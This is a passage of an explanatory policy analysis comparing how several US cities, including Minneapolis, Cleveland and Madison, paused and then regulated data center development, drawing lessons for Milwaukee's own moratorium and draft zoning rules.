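The Minneapolis council needed nine of its 13 votes to override the veto and fell short on November 20. McBride (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* that the pause ended the next day with no new rules. The council sent a new ordinance to the planning commission, which will hold a hearing on December 14. A final council vote is due on December 17, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). If the ordinance passes that day, the city will have gone nearly four weeks without a pause or rules.

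A longer pause might not have prevented this. The staff had finished their research and written rules that the mayor was willing to sign, but the council and the mayor disagreed about who should decide on each project. The public was also divided. MPR News found that the vast majority of about 1,600 written comments opposed data centers and almost half called for a ban, while construction unions wanted looser rules than the council was considering.

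Milwaukee's draft is less likely to cause the same dispute, because it would require a council vote only for data centers over 60,000 square feet. But the council could still add a controversial amendment late in the process. In Wisconsin, a gap of even one day could let a developer lock in the old rules.

The only developer known to have withdrawn a project in Minneapolis did so after public opposition. The company had planned to buy the former Star Tribune newspaper printing plant, next to apartment buildings in the downtown North Loop neighborhood. The plant appears to be inside the exempted area, so unless the project exceeded 350,000 square feet, it was probably stopped by public pressure rather than by the pause.

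### Cleveland: too little time to write rules

Cleveland's pause began when council member Charles Slife proposed stopping permits for a year. About a week later, the developer Sam Khouri applied to build a $1.6 billion data center campus on a 35-acre truck yard. The campus would have needed 150 megawatts, according to WYSU's *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village* (2026).

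NEOtrans' *Data center rejection prompts reaction* reported that Slife was concerned the developer was seeking approval before the zoning laws could change. The timing shows that Milwaukee took a real risk while its own pause was under review. It doesn't prove Slife was right, because a project of that size takes months to prepare.

Cleveland rejected the permit for its largest proposed data center on May 14, two months before the pause existed. A spokesperson said only that the application had not passed zoning review. The city thus stopped the project under its ordinary rules, at least for now.

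Cleveland's council cut the proposed pause from nearly a year to three months in committee. Council member Tanmay Shah asked for six months and lost. Council President Blaine Griffin wanted environmental protections but did not want to suggest that the city was "closed for business," Signal Cleveland reported. Construction workers who supported data centers filled the hearing room, though there is no direct evidence that they persuaded the committee to shorten the pause.

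The full council approved the shorter pause 14 to 1 on July 15. During the pause, the city would not review or approve new standalone data centers or expansions of existing ones, according to City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Milwaukee lets a single project seek an exception through a planned development, but Cleveland's summary mentions no similar option. That could matter to H5, which already operates a data center downtown. NEOtrans' *Cleveland data center plans to expand* described the company's expansion plans while the council was considering the pause.

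The committee's chairman, Brian Kazy, expected to have rules before the council by September 14. This was optimistic because the council had only one meeting scheduled between July 15 and that date, and Kazy wanted a working group that included both strong supporters and strong opponents of data centers.

By October 12, a Cleveland council member was saying the city needed another 90 days to draft the rules (Castele, 2026, *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers*). Two days before the deadline, the council was set to extend the pause to early 2027 (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027*). The result of that vote is unconfirmed. The July ordinance allowed only one extension of up to three months, so an extended pause would end in mid-January unless the council changed the law again.

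### Madison: draft rules with two weeks to spare

Madison's pause has come closest to working as planned. In June, city officials expected to propose draft rules in September and have the council vote on them, probably in December, according to IB Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*. Staff presented a framework on September 29 and revised it after public meetings. The council received the full ordinance on November 24, and the Plan Commission will vote on a recommendation on January 11, 2027. That leaves the council 13 days to act before the pause expires.

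The proposed ordinance uses size to decide where a data center may go.

| Floor area | Where Madison would allow it |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 sq ft | Business and commercial districts, including downtown |
| 10,000–50,000 sq ft | Most employment districts, and campus institutional districts |
| 50,000–75,000 sq ft | Industrial and airport districts, with buffers |
| Over 75,000 sq ft | Nowhere |

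Staff made the rules stricter in response to public comments. According to the City of Madison, they lowered the maximum size from 100,000 to 75,000 square feet and increased the required distance between the largest category of data centers and residential areas from 300 to 500 feet. They also added a 300-foot buffer from other non-industrial areas. Data centers larger than 10,000 square feet would have to be at least 1,000 feet apart, so that a developer could not assemble a campus from several buildings. Data centers would not be allowed on ground floors in most of the city.

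Milwaukee's draft would allow a slightly smaller maximum than Madison's without site-specific zoning, but it would limit data centers to heavy industrial land. Madison would allow the smallest ones in ordinary business districts, where they could use an upper floor of an existing building. That makes sense because Madison found about 10 properties with data centers, three of them as the principal use, and had received no complaints about any of them. The proposed rules would permit all of these existing data centers.

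Madison's planners believe that limiting the size and location of data centers would also limit their mechanical equipment, so they would be no noisier than similar-sized buildings already in the city. This is reasonable for ordinary server rooms but less certain for AI data centers. At the power density of the Midtown proposal, a 75,000-square-foot data center would draw 35 to 40 megawatts and need much more cooling than most buildings that size. The noise plan Madison would also require is a better safeguard than a limit on floor area alone.

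The city describes limits on its legal powers that may also apply to Milwaukee. It says Wisconsin municipalities may regulate land use, building size and distance from other uses, but not water use, energy use or energy sources. It also says zoning can't treat AI data centers differently from other data centers. City officials added in June that they could not make community benefits a condition of zoning approval.

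If Madison is right, several parts of Milwaukee's draft are open to legal challenge, including the closed-loop cooling condition and the local hiring requirement, and a megawatt limit could be too. Milwaukee might have a better case if it used expected power demand only to decide which body reviews a project, because that would not limit anyone's electricity use. Madison's page gives the city's legal position but cites no court ruling, so Milwaukee's City Attorney may reach a different conclusion. Minneapolis faces a similar limit because Minnesota's building code controls building systems, and the city plans to make developers report their expected energy and water use instead.

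### Sheboygan and Seattle: research first

Sheboygan began its pause by educating the public. In September it scheduled four talks, by an electric utility executive, a university researcher, an energy policy specialist and a municipal finance adviser. After the talks, officials planned to bring in a zoning lawyer and discuss the rules with the whole council. The rules were still unfinished in the fall, but City Administrator Casey Bradley told The Business News that the city hoped to have a policy before the 12-month pause ended.

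When alders introduced its ordinance, the pause was to last 365 days or until new zoning rules took effect, "whichever is later." Read literally, that would keep the pause in place for a full year even if the council finished the rules early, and indefinitely if it never finished them. Madison and Milwaukee chose whichever comes first. The council may have corrected the wording before adopting the ordinance, because The Business News described the final version as a 12-month pause that could be extended by six months with further approval.

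An indefinite moratorium would be risky. Madison says a city may use a moratorium only to develop rules, and that any extension must be short and serve specific objectives.

In a separate resolution, Seattle's council told city departments and the mayor's office what to study. Residents can check the city's work against the resolution, but it doesn't guarantee that rules will follow. The outcome is not yet known. Washington law generally limits the first term of a moratorium to six months, or a year if the city has a work plan for its studies.

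### Short deadlines and small exemptions

Cities that chose short pauses have usually needed more time. Lexington, Kentucky, first paused data center development from June 9 to October 31, 2026, according to lexingtonky.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County*. LEX 18's *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027* (2026) reported that the council voted 11 to 0 on October 8 to extend the pause through October 2027.

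On February 11, Cincinnati imposed a three-month interim control on data center development. Less than a month later, its planning commission was due to consider a nine-month extension, according to the city's *Interim Development Control Overlay #89 "Data Centers" and Zoning Study*. The city was still holding public meetings on its zoning study in October.

A short pause makes the council justify any extension sooner. But staff must prepare that extension while they are still writing the rules, and developers can't tell when they will be able to apply. Three months may be enough to adopt rules that are already drafted, but it has not been enough to research and write them.

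Madison took 315 days from approving its pause to introducing its ordinance. At that pace, Milwaukee's ordinance would reach the council in late August 2027, about 50 days before the first anniversary of the vote. Milwaukee took 81 days to pass the pause alone. It started with a long draft, so it should be able to move faster than Madison, but a year is still a fairly tight schedule.

A city can act much faster if it leaves most of the details for later. Akron, Ohio, announced on June 25 that it would require special approval for new data centers. The planning commission would review each proposal and suggest conditions before sending it to the council, according to Signal Akron. The council passed the measure on July 27 (Biviano, 2026, *Summary of Ordinance No. 251-2026*).

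This is close to what Milwaukee's construction industry wanted, and it took 32 days. It would be less effective in Wisconsin, which limits a city's power to refuse special permission, but it is still evidence that a city can define data centers and require a review long before it finishes detailed standards.

Madison's experience supports Alderman Robert Bauman's complaint that Milwaukee was treating all data centers alike. Madison's pause exempted data centers under 10,000 square feet. The city's three principal-use data centers are all smaller than that, so similar businesses could still open during the pause. The same threshold in Milwaukee would have exempted small colocation businesses, but also an AI facility of about 5 megawatts, assuming Midtown's power density.

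Minneapolis automatically exempted downtown projects under the size limit from its pause. Milwaukee allows exceptions almost anywhere but requires a hearing and a council vote. The Minneapolis approach is simpler for developers and better suited to reusing particular empty buildings, while Milwaukee's gives neighbors more say.

These cases are too few and too recent to show which design works best. All five pauses began in 2026, during the same national backlash against data centers, and most have not ended. Madison had received no applications by the end of November, and nobody had approached Sheboygan when it adopted its pause, so neither case shows how a pause fares against a determined developer. No developer is known to have sued over any of the five, perhaps because the ordinances are legally sound, or because suing over a temporary delay is rarely worth the cost.

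Writing rules took longer than officials expected in Cleveland and Madison, as it had in Milwaukee before the pause. The evidence on timing is stronger because these cities have different laws and politics.

### State and federal law

State legislation could make much of this local work irrelevant. Sheboygan's ordinance cites "anticipated changes to state law" as one reason for its pause and directs staff to propose amendments if the law changes. Madison, however, says a city can't use a moratorium to wait for the state to act.

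The cities' accounts do not mention a Wisconsin bill that would override local zoning of data centers. Madison's list of its powers, which was still on its website after the Plan Commission's November 30 meeting, indicates that no such law was in force by then. Officials disagree about what current law allows. Bradley and Alderman Alanza Grawien said state statutes prevent Sheboygan from banning data centers outright. Madison, however, proposes to ban hyperscale data centers, and the law firm Boardman Clark believes zoning can prohibit data centers entirely. A size limit like Madison's would be easier to defend than a total ban because it still allows smaller data centers.

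The US Senate approved a bill in November to speed up permitting reviews and make data centers pay for energy costs, according to an MPR News headline. Senate approval alone does not make it law. Federal permitting reviews are separate from city zoning, so faster reviews would not by themselves require Milwaukee to accept an application. The energy cost provision would matter more to We Energies' customers than to the city's planners.

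Wisconsin's new Legislature convenes in January 2027, about nine months before Milwaukee's pause is due to end. The state limited local moratoria in the 2011 act that the Realtors supported. If lawmakers did the same for data centers in the spring, Milwaukee might have to rewrite its permanent rules just as they reached the council.
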